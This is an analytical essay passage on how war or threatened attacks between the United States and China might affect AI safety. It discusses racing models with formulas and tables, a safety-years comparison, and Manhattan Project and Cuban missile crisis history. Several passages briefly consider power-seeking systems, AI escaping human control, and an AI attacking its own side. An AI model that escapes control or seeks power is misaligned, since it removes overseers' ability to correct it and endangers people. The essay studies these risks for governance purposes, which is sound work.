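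Two rivals can both benefit from research on keeping AI under control, and in peacetime they can read each other's papers. Rendall and colleagues expect that even a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on this research. A war would probably end that cooperation, along with any inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the 2025 attacks, and a country that feared another strike on its data centres would be just as reluctant to let foreigners inspect them.

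A country that had lost its largest data centres might move its AI development to smaller, hidden or underground sites. Outside testers would find it harder to get in, and even the country's own government might struggle to supervise every site. Any later agreement to halt development would be harder to enforce if nobody had a complete list of sites. Concentrating the work in one secure site would make supervision easier but leave the project vulnerable to a single attack.

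War could also make governments more willing to use systems they had not fully tested. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it instead, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. If war raised the risk of holding back to 50%, the same reasoning would justify building a system with a 49% chance of escaping control.

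Armed forces have taken smaller risks of this kind before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites the rapid shift from biplanes to jets in the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The toll was partly due to the large number of new pilots in training. President Eisenhower later allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

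### What the threat of attack does

A threat could do some of this damage without a war, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to skip tests and hide its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the threats continue for years, each state will want AI that can watch and resist its rivals, which may favour the kind of power-seeking system that is hardest to control. They concede that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse the threats would make this.

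But threats might also slow AI and so give researchers more time. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium under threatened sabotage and high under something like today's lightly regulated industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the overall effect on safety could be good or bad. It probably depends on whether a developer believes it will be left alone if it slows down. If it expects an attack whatever it does, the threat only gives it a reason to hurry.

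### How much safety a delay buys

One way to compare peace with war is to multiply the time left before a dangerous system arrives by the share of effort that goes into safety. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Years available | Share of effort on safety | Safety-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Threat of attack, but no war | 1.5 | 20% | 0.3 |
| War, with safety neglected | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
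| War, break-even | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |
| War, with safety protected | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |

In the third row, the war doubles the time available, but less safety work gets done than in peace. With 10% of research going to safety, the war would have to add four years to match peace, which is near the top of the one to five years that strikes on compute might add. The table also assumes that total research effort stays the same. If the war halved it, developers would have to put 30% of what was left into safety to match peace.

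The result depends just as much on what peace would be like. If a rival holds off attacking only because it thinks it can still win the race, the race must be very close, and Katzke and Futerman warn that the leader will then have no spare time for safety. Two years of peace with 5% of effort on safety would give only 0.1 safety-years, less than any war in the table. So people who think companies already neglect safety have more reason to expect a delay to help, even a violent one. They would still have to weigh that benefit against the deaths and the risk of nuclear war.

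Safety-years also differ in value. Some researchers think they learn most about controlling advanced AI from the most capable systems, which may also help with the research. If they are right, an extra year with today's models is worth less than a year with better ones. Extra time is more reliably useful for passing laws, building institutions and negotiating, which better models cannot speed up much.

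A delay won by strikes may do little to make AI safer. The attacker has shown that it is a threat, so the victim will probably spend much of the extra time protecting its programme and building AI that can defeat the attacker. If the victim still reaches superintelligence first, it will have less reason to treat the attacker generously. The attacker might demand monitoring in return for ending the strikes, but a country forced to accept monitoring has strong reason to evade it. If the two sides had instead agreed to wait for the same length of time, they could have spent it on joint research and testing.

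The effect of a war also depends on whose programme it delays. Suppose the leading state is two years from building a dangerous system and its rival is three years away. If the rival's strikes set the leader back by two years, the rival finishes first, only one year later than the leader would have. For a longer delay, the war would have to slow both programmes.

### When war might make AI safer

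A war would be most likely to cause a useful delay if it destroyed much of the world's chip production. Both the United States and China would then have less new compute, and neither could easily overtake the other. The delay would help most if AI progress depended on very large experiments and safety research did not. It would help much less if each government gave its remaining chips to one crash programme, or if better algorithms soon made up for the lost hardware.

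If a nuclear power went to war to stop an AI project, at the risk of its own destruction, governments that had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might also start to take it seriously. But they might fear the enemy rather than AI, and conclude that they needed a more powerful system as soon as possible. An accident in which an AI system attacked its own side would be more likely to make them cautious about AI itself.

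War would do the most lasting good for AI safety if it led to an enforced agreement. If breaking the rules leaves a developer worse off than following them, careful developers no longer lose out to reckless ones. Defeat forced Iraq to accept inspections, but nobody could impose them on the United States or China in the same way, because both could answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. A limited conflict could more plausibly lead to an agreement by convincing both governments that neither can finish its AI project safely. They would still need ways to check each other's compliance, and these would be easier to set up before a war.

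A leading state might also use a war to gain time. Aschenbrenner argues that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it to do extra safety work. A successful strike on the lagging state would widen that lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead this way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. A government that had just attacked a nuclear power would also fear revenge, which would make it harder to slow AI development.

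### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why rivalry makes developers take fewer precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

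A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams have similar abilities, and one that cuts corners can easily overtake the others.

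Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ/(en).

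Teams choose this level of safety, or complete safety if µ is at least en. As long as s is below 1, doubling either enmity or the number of teams halves the safety that teams choose.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know every team's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
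|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger or leaves it the same. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak and to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind.

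When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The model doesn't include attacks, but it gives a rough idea of what one would do. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses 60% safety. If a war raises enmity to 1, the leader will need twice the lead to stay that safe. It might gain that lead by setting its rival back. But if the lagging state attacks and cuts the lead to 0.1, with enmity at 1, safety falls to 10%. An attack that permanently removed the only rival would end the race and the reason to cut corners on safety, but strikes on compute are unlikely to do that.

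The model does not show that wartime secrecy would make AI safer. Teams in the model are protected by not knowing how capable their own systems are, but people on a secret project would still know this. The model also covers only knowledge of capabilities, whereas secrecy hides safety techniques too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement.

The model leaves out much else that matters in a war. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot pause, learn from an accident or attack each other. They know exactly how much risk they are taking. Their enmity also never exceeds 1, the level above which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The main lesson is that hostility and close competition can make even rational developers take risks that threaten them all.

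### What changes if states can wait

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states learn over time. Each state starts at a low or middle level of knowledge and has a chance of advancing in every period. A state can wait or deploy a version of the technology that it does not fully understand. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

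As in the earlier model, more enmity never reduces the danger. But when enmity is high, a race can be more dangerous if one state is somewhat behind than if the two are close. The lagging state may gamble on deploying its technology now if that technology is good enough to give it a real chance. It might be more careful if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance more safely, and it might give up if it were much further behind.

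This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by attacking a rival's AI project. A strike that set the rival back by a year or two but left it with good researchers and many of its chips could create this kind of desperate but capable competitor. The leader might then take more risks too, to finish before the rival caused a disaster.

Safety research can also make a disaster more likely in this model, because states may deploy a dangerous technology sooner if it becomes somewhat safer. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither does so until one of them has learned to use the technology safely. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a concern when enmity is high, because states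 are then more willing to deploy the technology anyway. Governments at war might therefore have good reason to share some safety techniques with the enemy.

The draft is preliminary, and it too leaves out attacks. Its results also depend on states knowing how risky each version is, and current tests of AI are too imprecise to establish that.

### Safety and secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is a useful historical test because a government at war developed a dangerous technology in secret, partly for fear that Germany would get it first. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but Stafford and colleagues report that the project's physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders,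 later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Even in wartime, these scientists took the danger of catastrophe seriously. They investigated it and had good physical reasons to think it was remote. AI researchers have no comparable calculation that could show a new system to be safe, so they depend more on long testing and outside criticism, which are harder to get in a war.

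Secrecy also caused dangers of a more ordinary kind. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant knew too little about what they were making to store it safely. They did not know that a chain reaction in water takes much less uranium than a bomb does. Feynman had to insist that the plant could not be safe unless the army let him explain how the process worked. Secrecy also prevented people living near the first bomb test from being warned about fallout. Soviet spies still got into the project.

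The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it can be to stop a crash programme. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because the original reason for it had gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued because the United States was still at war with Japan. A government that started a crash AI programme out of fear of a rival might find new reasons to finish it after the rival had fallen behind.

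Carelessness also had causes other than war, however. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, when the work was no longer urgent but scientists were still doing dangerous experiments by hand.

### Arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

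The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best example of a nuclear scare followed by cooperation. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis probably helped, but the three countries had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and public anger about fallout had been growing for years. The crisis also ended without a war, so the frightened governments could still negotiate. The episode therefore supports the view that a near miss can make a dangerous technology safer, but is weak evidence that a war would do so.

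Even then, the agreement covered only what each side could check from a distance. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them. The Soviet Union also greatly expanded its missile forces, which no agreement limited until 1972. A scare over AI might similarly lead to a quick agreement on large data centres, which satellites can see, while research on better algorithms continued out of sight.
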